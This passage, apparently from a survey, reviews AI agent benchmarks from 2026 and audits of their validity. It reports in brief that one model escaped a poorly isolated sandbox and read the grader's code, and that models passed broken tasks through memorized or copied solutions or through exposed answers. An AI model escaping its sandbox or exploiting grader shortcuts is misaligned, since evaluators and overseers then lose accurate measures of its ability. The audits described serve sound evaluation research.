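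Generation introduces errors. Across the seven sets, the programs broke 12.7% of the required relationships between columns or rows, for example by drawing two related values independently. The answers still fit the flawed data because the software computes them from the finished database, but the simulated company is slightly less coherent. The documents are also unusually explicit, and 93% contain fragments of database code, such as the exact filter to apply. A manager writing a real memo would more likely explain that free staff drinks don't count as revenue and leave the analyst to find the right column.

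#### A company where decisions have consequences

Tomitsuka and colleagues simulate a food delivery platform in New York City in 2024, with 81 million orders. Restaurants, addresses and travel times come from public data, and no language model wrote any of the records. Delivery platforms must report their finances to the city, which allows a rare outside check. The simulated figures per delivery were within 5% of the official ones in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons.

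The agent can access the company's data warehouse but not the state of the simulation behind it. It investigates and files a decision, such as a list of accounts to ban, and the grader calculates the consequences. The grader credits a ban with the fraud it would prevent and subtracts the revenue lost from honest customers. Real data can't support this grading because undetected fraud has no label. In another task, the agent had to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work, and its plan lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 found that the bonuses served to avoid higher surge pay, and it saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. Overall, Opus had the best results of 14 models but scored 95 or more out of 100 on only 34.8% of tasks.

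These savings hold only under the simulator's assumptions about how couriers respond to pay, so Tomitsuka and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare agents, not as a forecast of how they would do at a real company. Keeping the answers hidden also requires better isolation of the test environment. During development, one model escaped a poorly isolated sandbox and read the grader's code, so the final runs used stricter isolation.

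The warehouse is enormous but tidy, with no abandoned tables and no totals that disagree. The three consultants who helped design it said this was the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues kept it tidy on purpose, because when two tables conflict, the right answer depends on conventions that nobody has written down. SynthCorp shows that a generated company can be messy and still have known answers, as long as its documents explain the conventions. But its documents explain them so plainly that the task gets much easier once the agent finds the right page. Neither project reproduces the common situation in which a convention is undocumented and only an employee can explain it.

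### Keeping the parts of a task in agreement

Suppose a developer creates a second version of Sarah's task by changing her from a bonus hunter to a regular customer. Under the policy, she may now receive 10%, or $74.50. If the developer forgets to update the expected final database, the test will fail an agent that grants the compensation and can pass one that wrongly refuses it.

A task has four parts that must agree: the instruction, the environment, a reference solution and the verifier. When people write these parts separately, they usually discover disagreements only through later audits. Rana and Ivanov call this problem artifact drift. Their construction method, Anchor, produces all four parts from a single specification.

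An expert first describes a type of work, such as buying stock to fill customer orders, including its rules and its aim. An engineer turns this into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the conditions they must meet and the quantity to minimize or maximize. The software then picks a set of values θ, such as prices, deadlines and stock levels, and passes the problem to a solver. If the solver finds no valid solution, the software discards the case. Otherwise the solver returns a solution and certifies that no other does better. From the solved specification S_θ, the software generates the whole task:

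(I_θ, E_θ, x*_θ, V_θ)

A task consists of a written instruction (I_θ), starting records (E_θ), a certified solution (x*_θ) and a verifier (V_θ). If a developer changes a price or a deadline, the software solves the problem again and regenerates all four parts.

The verifier accepts any final database that satisfies the rules at the lowest possible cost, whereas Thinkingbox requires one specific final database. In an example from Rana and Ivanov, two customers each order 10 units, the warehouse holds five, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and speed. The agent may buy from either supplier and give the warehouse's stock to either customer.

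They used the method to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source business system. Ten experts spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and review, and the software then generated the tasks in about 11 minutes. That is eight minutes of expert time per task, compared with 17 hours for TheAgentCompany. The comparison understates the work behind Anchor, though, because the 40 hours exclude the time engineers spent writing the constraint programs and the software that turns them into tasks.

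Rana and Ivanov confirmed that on all 300 tasks, an agent that did nothing scored zero and the certified solution earned full marks. They also searched 16,159 runs for any that followed the rules and still beat the supposed optimum, which would reveal a mistake in the specification or the verifier, and found none. The tasks were hard for the models of early 2026, which satisfied every rule in 25.9% of runs and reached the optimum in 17.4%.

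The method works only where experts can state the rules and the final records show the result. It leaves out negotiation, persuasion and unwritten judgment, and its instructions are more explicit than most requests from a colleague. The single specification can also be wrong. If the experts forget that large purchases need a manager's approval, the instruction, reference solution and verifier will all omit the rule, and an agent that skips the approval will get full marks.

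## Benchmarks drawn from real requests and company work

A simulated workplace contains only the requests that its builders thought of. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had people with customer support experience write 150 tasks for a fictional computer parts retailer. Such experts know what customers ask for, but their tasks don't show how common each kind of request is or what the experts left out. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead start from work that somebody wanted done. AlphaEval takes its tasks from companies, and ShellBench takes them from requests to personal assistants.

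### From a company's work to a test

Lu and colleagues built AlphaEval's 94 tasks with seven companies, in four stages. In the first stage, they chose partners with real work to share. Some of these companies sell agents to paying customers, while others, such as technology publishers, do work that an agent could take on.

They then spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly, because the first description of a task often left out most of the difficulty. One partner that handles clinical trial data said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the work also included identifying the phases of the trial, extracting the rules that trigger each step, matching them to fields on a form and checking the result. The two sides then agreed on a part of this work that would make a self-contained test, such as calculating the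 dates on which a patient may come in for each visit. Experts at the companies supplied or checked the right answers, often from past business decisions.

In the third stage, the companies put each task into a standard package containing the input files, the settings, a grading script and the request, which they left as vague as it originally was. Finally, Lu and colleagues ran strong agents on the tasks and revised the grading with the companies an average of three or four times.

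In one of the resulting tasks, an agent reads 24 résumés for an internship and picks six people to interview. Some criteria, such as an earlier internship of more than three months, are easy to check, while others, such as a passion for new technology, are not. The script compares the agent's picks with the company's real shortlist and computes an F1 score, which falls for both wrong picks and missed candidates. The agent needs a score of at least 0.6 to pass. If the real shortlist also had six names, the agent would have to pick four of them, and picking at random would score 0.25 on average.

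The type of grading depends on the task. For a purchasing task with a catalog of 2,000 circuit boards, a script checks that the chosen boards meet the requirements at the lowest cost. For a poetry app, an automated browser clicks through the pages. For investment reports, a judge model scores the text against a rubric. Every task uses at least two kinds of check, and the average is 2.8. Experts set the weight of each check, and the task's score is the weighted sum.

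### AlphaEval's results

The best of 14 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, and the worst scored 39.47. The overall score is the average of the scores in six occupational fields, so the 11 tasks in human resources together count as much as the 23 in procurement.

| Field | Tasks | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | 62.0 | 76.36 |
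| Procurement and operations | 23 | 61.7 | 88.09 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 56.3 | 70.95 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 55.8 | 70.35 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 38.6 | 50.06 |
| Human resources | 11 | 30.0 | 38.91 |

The low scores in human resources may reflect disagreement among recruiters as much as mistakes by agents. A real shortlist records one company's decision, and another experienced recruiter might have chosen differently from the same 24 résumés. Without a second recruiter's list for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the agent's poor judgment.

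Differences between the leading combinations are also less certain than they look. Lu and colleagues ran the best one three times and gave a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. A standard 95% interval from three runs would be about ±4.5 points, and 4.5 points is more than the best combination's lead over the runner-up, the same model in Cursor, which scored 61.85.

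Claude Opus 4.6 also served as the judge, so it graded its own reports. On 1,000 individual judgments, it agreed with two human experts about as often as they agreed with each other, and more often with the lenient expert than with the strict one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that judge models are known to favor their own output, and its overall agreement with the experts doesn't rule out that bias here.

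They also estimate that the 94 tasks represent 2,420 hours of professional work, and that the best combination delivers $110,000 to $165,000 worth of that work. But the dollar figure comes from multiplying each field's score by its labor cost, so a clinical schedule with half its dates right gets half the value, even though a clinic might not be able to use any of it.

The failures are more informative than the dollar figures. Lu and colleagues examined about 130 results and describe six kinds of failure:

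- An early mistake spoils everything after it. An agent that picks the wrong first day for a clinical trial gets every later visit date wrong.
- Agents do badly when the criteria are subjective. They scored two to three times higher on hiring tasks with measurable requirements than on those that called for an overall judgment of a person.
- Research turns up old or wrong facts. Harvey AI, a legal software company, had raised $160 million at a valuation of $8 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 instead reported an older round, of about $300 million at $3 billion, with no sign of doubt.
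- Parts of a long report contradict each other. A market is worth $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later.
- Agents misread or ignore constraints. When no purchase could meet all the requirements, most responses proposed one anyway.
- The output has the wrong format for whoever has to use it next, even when the analysis is reasonable.

Some of these failures, such as early mistakes that spoil later steps, are also familiar in programming, so Lu and colleagues go too far in calling them all specific to production and invisible to coding benchmarks. The impossible purchase is a better example of what company work adds. Anchor, which generates business tasks from a single specification, discards any case without a valid solution, so its tasks can't catch an agent that invents a solution when none exists.

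### From ten million requests to a hundred tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from much smaller jobs, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. It uses 10,456,576 anonymized requests from people who had agreed to share their conversations with personal assistants. Several members of the team work on OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses in the comparison.

They used a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, with similar requests getting similar lists. They then grouped the lists into clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm. Given 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, GPT-6.1 Sol classified 233 clusters as coherent and wrote a short scenario for each.

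Developers then turned scenarios into tasks. For each one, a developer invented a user and filled a workspace with emails, receipts, calendars, chat logs and saved web pages, often including outdated records or phishing messages. An automated system and two people checked the workspace for realism. The developer then wrote the request and the grading criteria, and a second automated review used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to check whether the task was fair and hard enough. Two senior reviewers both had to accept each task. Koc and colleagues finished with 100 tasks, 90 graded with written rubrics and ten with code tests. The typical request is 43 words long, and the median workspace for the rubric-graded tasks has 188 files.

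The tasks therefore take their subjects from real demand, but not their people, files or traps. The selection also favors common requests, because it kept only the largest clusters, and then favors difficult versions of those requests. A pass rate on ShellBench does not estimate how often an assistant succeeds with an ordinary request.

The 90 rubrics contain 721 criteria, 381 of which concern safety, such as keeping private details out of a message. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, independently of the others, would pass 66% of its attempts.

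The December 2026 version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. Averaged over the harnesses, the top three models were GPT-6 Astra, which passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6 Luna came last at 18.8%. As in AlphaEval, the harness affected the scores.

Each model attempted every task three times under the same settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. Like Claude Opus 5 on the Thinkingbox tasks, it tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Across all models, 59.9% of the sets of three attempts included at least one pass, and 26.5% were all passes. Some of this inconsistency may come from the judge, which graded each attempt only once.

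### Does a good dinner count without its sources?

In one ShellBench task, the agent must find a dinner spot in London that evening for a woman named Zainab and three friends. It must write a concise note that recommends one place, rules out the near-misses and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

The answer is somewhere in 180 files. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but according to a newer email it has closed for a private event. Baan Thai has a table, but at its more distant branch. One friend is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 and noted both allergies.

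Of 846 attempts, 828 (98%) chose Kesar Kitchen, but only 220 (26%) passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required sources. Without that criterion, 738 attempts (87%) would have passed.

The first reason to fail them is that the request asked for the files. A reader also needs to know which record the agent relied on when two disagree about whether a restaurant is open. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, adds that finding information and preserving it through to the final answer are different abilities. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday tasks on the live web, provides independent evidence that agents lose information along the way. In one task, a user wanted official US wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the figures also cover software testers, which the user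 needed to know, but left this out of the files it delivered.

The hidden criterion requires more than the request does. To pass, a note must identify five records: the group chat, Zainab's calendar, a spreadsheet of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. A sensible person could consider the booking and the calendar decisive and never mention the voucher, especially in a note that is supposed to be concise. In one run that Koc and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the five. The published counts do not separate such notes from those that named no source. Naming a file is also weak evidence that the agent used it, and Koc and colleagues say their counts cannot show which records an agent read.

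A note with no sources deserves to fail, because the user asked for them. Failing a note with three of the five sources is harder to justify, and all-or-nothing grading gives it the same score as a note that sends a guest with a shellfish allergy to a restaurant that cooks with shrimp paste. Separate figures for the right choice and for complete sources would be more useful. Someone who wants help with dinner would look at the 98%, while someone who has to justify an expense claim would care about the sources.

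The question affects most of the benchmark, because 77 of the 100 tasks have a criterion about naming sources. It seems unlikely that three quarters of ordinary requests to an assistant ask which files it used. But Koc and colleagues can't release the request data for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check this or any other way the tasks might differ from what people ask. They have marked 20 of the finished tasks for public release.

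Omissions also count as safety failures. In a task about drafting a text message, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion about covering a child's school pickup. An answer could fail by not mentioning the pickup, so the failed attempts did not necessarily propose leaving the child at school.

Huang and colleagues measured how much a pass rate depends on the strictness of the grading. Their judge scores each part of an answer from 1 to 5, and an attempt passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. The 19 main combinations of model and harness passed 31.72% of their attempts at that threshold. They would have passed 53.86% at a threshold of 75%, and only 7.38% at 95%. The ranking of the combinations barely changed between 75% and 90%. Strict grading can therefore still show which agent is better, but its pass rate is a poor measure of whether an agent is good enough.

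The choice of judge matters more for the ranking. ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also helped screen the clusters and tasks, and it is itself ranked third, 1.1 points behind the leader. Koc and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 278 criteria and found 89.9% agreement. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. One mistaken fail on a criterion fails the whole attempt, so some good attempts probably failed, but nobody compared verdicts on whole tasks. The sample also wasn't designed to compare models, so it can't rule out a small bias toward the judge's own answers, which could reorder the top three. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5.4 as the judge and leaving it out of the ranking.

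### How realistic tasks go out of date

Tasks taken from real life go out of date as circumstances change. Several of AlphaEval's partners raised their standards during the project as agents improved. The correct answer to a question about a company's latest funding round changes with each new round.

Tasks on live websites go out of date fastest. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, had expired within a year. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents that navigate by sight, 13 of 100 public tasks had a reference answer that no longer matched the website or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. An agent could answer these tasks correctly and still be marked wrong. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.

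If nobody maintains a benchmark, each team repairs it in its own way. This happened with WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. *Fara-7B* (2025) removed about 48 tasks as impossible and updated the dates in another 50. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that the company Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, and that another company, Skyvern, made tasks easier. One task had asked for a five-star cookie recipe, and Skyvern's version accepted 4.5 stars. The WebVoyager scores these teams published therefore come from different tests.

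Regular maintenance can prevent this. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) includes a written maintenance policy for its benchmark, KNOWS. People will periodically check the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on website data, log every change as a new version and archive the old ones. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes a more automated check. Software replays recorded visits on the live site without using a language model, and keeps the task if at least three visits still reach the right page. Otherwise, a strong model is told exactly what to find and tests whether the task is still possible. Developers then try to repair tasks that fail both checks.

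#### Replacing the tasks

Maintenance keeps old tasks working but doesn't keep them relevant. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval-Live*, plan to issue a new set of tasks each quarter and leave each published set unchanged, so that scores within a release stay comparable. They start from the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public directory of add-ons for agents, and group them by the kind of work they support. Each group's weight is its share of total popularity:

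weight of a group = popularity of its skills / popularity of all the skills

The weights determine how many task ideas each group receives. The developers then build the tasks, test them on several models and select a final set. For the first release, they selected 105 of 157 candidates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 13 models, with 66.7%.

Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are only a rough guide to demand, since they don't show how often people use a skill or how much they value it. The final selection weakens the link to demand further, because its formula requires only one task from each family and doesn't have to preserve the weights.

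The same formula also makes the ranking partly circular. Li, Tang and colleagues ranked five models in a pilot, then preferred tasks on which the higher-ranked model did at least as well as the lower-ranked one. The five models finished in the same relative order on the published leaderboard. The selection was also supposed to remove tasks that every pilot model passed or failed. But under the stricter public rule, all 13 models passed the same 19 tasks and all failed another 27, so only the other 59 distinguish between models. GPT-5.4, which finished second, also judged the parts of the work that fixed checks could not cover.

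#### Grading against today's web

In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues fix the grading criteria and accept any answer that meets them. In one of the 77 tasks, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studio apartments that meet the user's conditions. A program recalculates the monthly cost, and a judge model opens the cited listings to check the rent and availability date. If a page won't load, the claim counts as unverified, not false. The best agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, each passed 54.55% of the tasks.

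To see how quickly such answers go out of date, Huang and colleagues graded the same stored answers to all 77 tasks three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Repeated grading by the same judge usually varied by less than a point, so most of the drop probably came from changes on the web. A user who acted on a month-old recommendation would have encountered the same changes.

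Scores did not consistently fall when Huang and colleagues ran three agents again after 30 days and graded each run promptly. The ranking also stayed the same, although about one in eight comparisons between two agents on individual tasks came out differently. Agents on the live web can be compared fairly only if they are run and graded at about the same time, because grading one of them a month late would lower its score by more than seven points.

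## Audits of benchmark tasks and graders

When an agent fails a task, either the agent made a mistake or the test is faulty. A refund test may check for a rule that isn't in the instructions, or its verifier may accept only one of two correct refunds. A pass can be just as misleading if the verifier misses an error. Auditors look for these faults by running a correct solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. They also compare the instructions with what the verifier checks, and read failed traces to see whether the agent did the task correctly.

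Audits matter more as agents improve. Suppose 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are impossible. An agent that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, and the impossible ones make up 18% of its failures. An agent that solves 85 of the 90 fails 15, and the share rises to 67%. Developers who select tasks for difficulty also collect broken ones. About a third of the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor, a shared evaluation system, were broken.

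### A checklist for benchmark developers

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. It has one part on task validity (whether the task tests the right ability) and another on outcome validity (whether the verifier's result is correct). A third part covers reporting, because developers can't always remove a flaw and users then need to know its effect.

| Part | Examples of what developers should check |
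|---|---|
| Task validity | Outside services stay available; no data remains from earlier tasks; the agent can't reach the answers; a reference solution passes |
| Outcome validity | The verifier accepts equivalent wording and every correct final state; it notices changes to unrelated records; guessing fails; a judge model agrees with people |
| Reporting | The data and code are public; developers estimate the effect of known flaws; results include statistical uncertainty and baselines |

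Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

A flaw in τ-bench lets an agent that returns only empty replies pass 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In those tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and empty replies also leave the database unchanged.

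An agent that reads the policy and explains the refusal deserves its passes, so not all airline scores are 38 points too high. But we can't tell that agent from a silent one by the score alone. Sarah Martinez's task in Thinkingbox avoids this problem because a correct refusal there includes opening a ticket and leaving it on hold.

OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated agents' performance. Its verifier looked for particular elements on web pages, so 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke when websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones can lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

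The checklist also helped Zhu and colleagues repair their own cybersecurity benchmark, CVE-Bench. One check passed agents that showed signs of attempting an attack, whether or not the attack worked, which inflated measured performance by 32.5 points. They discovered another flaw because agents passed the same check in every trial run, which seemed implausible.

The two kinds of validity can be hard to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues describe the τ-bench flaw as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome checks in another. Their assessments apply only to the benchmark versions they examined, and developers have since corrected some τ-bench tasks.

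### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives an agent a problem report and the code as it was before the fix, then runs hidden tests on the agent's change. OpenAI knew many of the original tasks were faulty, so it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task. In August 2024, it published 500 of these tasks as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on this set and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

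OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 418 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. If no agent could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

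Some models still passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then probed models from three companies for memorized material, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A score affected by both problems is hard to interpret, because faulty tests lower the scores of capable agents while memorized answers raise scores, especially on faulty tasks that require an unstated detail.

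OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit procedure.

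An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents built on Codex then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out a missing detail. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This process led OpenAI to classify 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

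In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a first opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the pipeline's analysis. They classified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The flaws were mainly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify, so they reject working solutions.
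- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

The engineers' judgments overlapped with the flaw categories from the agent review in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The engineers also found several flaws in one task more often.

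"Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, so the filter seems to have raised few false alarms. However, the engineers knew the tasks were suspicious, and they eventually saw the pipeline's reasoning. The other 445 tasks received no deeper review, so both percentages leave out any broken tasks among them. Low-coverage tests are the most likely to have been missed, because an incomplete solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

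Models can pass broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks remain after removing the 200 that the agent review rejected. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the detail that the tests required. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

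OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, and called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers for testing models. OpenAI published the audit around the release of a new model, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes. It competes on the leaderboards it audits, so it has an interest in how people read them. But it had also endorsed this benchmark and created the previous one, and both audits went against its earlier judgment.

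### Why a project's own tests make poor graders

SWE-Bench Pro, like SWE-bench, builds its tasks from problem reports, code changes and tests in the history of software projects. People wrote these to work with each other, often over a long discussion. A report didn't have to be complete, because a developer could ask questions. The tests only had to confirm that one particular change worked.

One task in SWE-bench Verified came from a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The developer who implemented it wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. This made sense within the project because the function existed by the time anyone ran the tests. But an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check its code.

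Another task came from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three reported problems. The agent receives only one of the reports, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

Low test coverage has a similar origin. In a working project, a maintainer usually reads a change before accepting it, so the tests don't have to catch everything. The benchmark uses the tests without the maintainer's review, and maintainers who have reviewed passing code from agents would have rejected some of it.

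Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to bring maintainers' judgment back into grading. The tasks still come from software repositories, but open-source maintainers help write the grading criteria, which cover design as well as correctness. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 45.5%. A low top score shows room for improvement but doesn't show that the grading is sound; SWE-Bench Pro's top score was also low at first, at 23.3%.

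### Scores without the intended ability

OpenAI's audits mostly looked for tests that are unfair to honest work. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could earn a score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They call a benchmark's setup valid only if success requires that ability. The setup includes the scoring and everything the agent can read, change or learn from during a run.

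They divide a failure into three steps. The setup exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score overstates the agent's ability. Where they have a fair comparison, they measure the overstatement as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

Shao and colleagues examined all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering problems, such as training a very small model or making a program run faster. They found a shortcut in 24 of the tasks.

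| Source of the shortcut | Tasks | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer | 4 | Someone has already published the best solution |
| Hidden state | 8 | The agent can read answers or settings that it should have to work out |
| Predictable test data | 1 | The way the data was generated reveals a solution |
| Feedback during the run | 0 | Repeated responses from the grader reveal the answer |
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | The grader measures the wrong thing or credits invalid work |
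| None found | 12 | – |

Hidden state and the evaluation pipeline account for 19 of the 24 tasks. These tasks repeat a few construction mistakes. Developers put the verifier's files in the same environment as the agent's workspace, where the agent could read them. In timed tasks, the grader ran the program several times on identical input, so a program could reuse earlier results instead of recomputing them. Fixed inputs make runs repeatable and easy to compare, which is probably why developers chose them.

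Shao and colleagues recommend general fixes: keeping answers in a separate environment that only the grader can access, using new secret inputs for each timed run, clearing stored results between runs and checking the whole output.

Agents don't always use the shortcuts exposed to them. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables. It could read the expected results in its environment but ignored them and wrote a real program. In another, the agent had to search for an efficient sorting procedure and submitted a published one, which earned full marks. The published procedure would be useful to an engineer who needed one, but the score doesn't measure the agent's ability to search for a new one. The 66.7% in the paper's abstract is therefore a rate of exposure, not of cheating. At least one of the flaws, inconsistent settings, could even lower scores,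 because it can force a zero whatever the agent does.

Shao and colleagues have no measurement of G for AutoLab. Their five measurements come from other tests and range from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. The largest comes from a task to summarize a book chapter, where the agent submitted nothing and received full marks. They picked these cases because a comparison was available, so the range is weak evidence of how inflated a typical score is.

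### Why realism makes both kinds of validity harder

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a report for an investor can be answered well in many ways. The developer must foresee all of them or rely on a judge model, which also makes mistakes. Longer tasks contain more requirements, and the developer can forget to state or check any of them. When a task involves more state, the verifier has more records to compare and the developer has more files to keep out of the agent's reach. Shao and colleagues point out that the tools, files and feedback that make a test realistic are also where shortcuts appear.

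Vague requests are the hardest case. OpenAI counts an underspecified prompt as a flaw, while the companies behind AlphaEval left their requests vague because real requests are. The two positions are compatible if the agent can find the missing information in its environment or ask for it, or if the verifier accepts every reasonable interpretation. ShellBench's dinner task meets neither condition because it has a hidden list of required sources.

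*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, the largest survey of such flaws, supports part of this argument. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major issues, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 20.6% for agents and tool use, 38.4% for professional work and 42.2% for safety tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to complex environments and grading. Grading may matter more, since coding benchmarks often have elaborate environments, yet their rate was only 14.1%. In the safety tests, about half of the issues concerned the evaluation.

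### What AI auditors catch and miss

Those percentages depend on how often the auditor is right. Wang and colleagues checked 56 of its major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. If the 73% rate held for all its major findings, the share of tasks with major issues would be closer to a fifth than a quarter. The auditor also missed some issues, fully identifying 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 fixed separately.

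AI auditors are good at noticing when two parts of a task are inconsistent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 defects in 102 scientific tasks that had already passed several rounds of expert review. In one, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the agent had to list drugs by their chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names. The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12 defects.

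People can miss such contradictions because they know what they meant. In a biology task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged this, but the human reviewers had missed it, perhaps because an expert would see a good reason to drop the samples.

Experts do better than models at finding problems that involve a field's conventions. Experts had identified 24 separate issues in 50 biology tasks. The best single model found 13 of these (54.2%), and the five models together found 20 (83.3%). The four that the models failed to pin down mostly involved scientific conventions. One was an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio", which no model caught even partially.

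The five-model audit cost under $15, but it produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, minor points or debatable scientific choices. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort the findings that didn't match a known issue. That is a modest amount of money and time to spend on a benchmark that other people will use for years, though the sorting requires someone who understands the subject. Their method also excludes open-ended conversations and agents whose actions have irreversible effects in the real world, so it doesn't yet cover much of what a customer service agent does.

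Some flaws in a task appear only when an agent runs it. Wang and colleagues audited some benchmarks both from the task files alone and with traces, the records of agents' runs. On average, the file-only audits found only 53% of the major issues that the audits with traces found. An auditor that sees an agent fail may look for a flaw in the task to explain the failure, but Wang and colleagues report a test suggesting that failures did not drive the additional findings.

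An auditor can miss shortcuts even with traces. Shao and colleagues compared their judge model with human labels on 53 attempts at scientific problems. The judge flagged 31 attempts for copying a published solution, 29 of which people had also labeled as copying, but it missed 9 of the 38 that people labeled that way. It found no problems in five test sets, but four of those were internal, so outsiders can't easily check them.

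AI auditors are therefore most useful for finding suspicious tasks with little effort, with people making the final decision. But the tasks they don't flag may then go unreviewed. Reviewers could estimate how many flawed tasks the auditor misses by checking a random sample of unflagged ones, as some product teams do with answers their judge model scored highly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro would have been stronger with such a sample from the 445 unflagged tasks.

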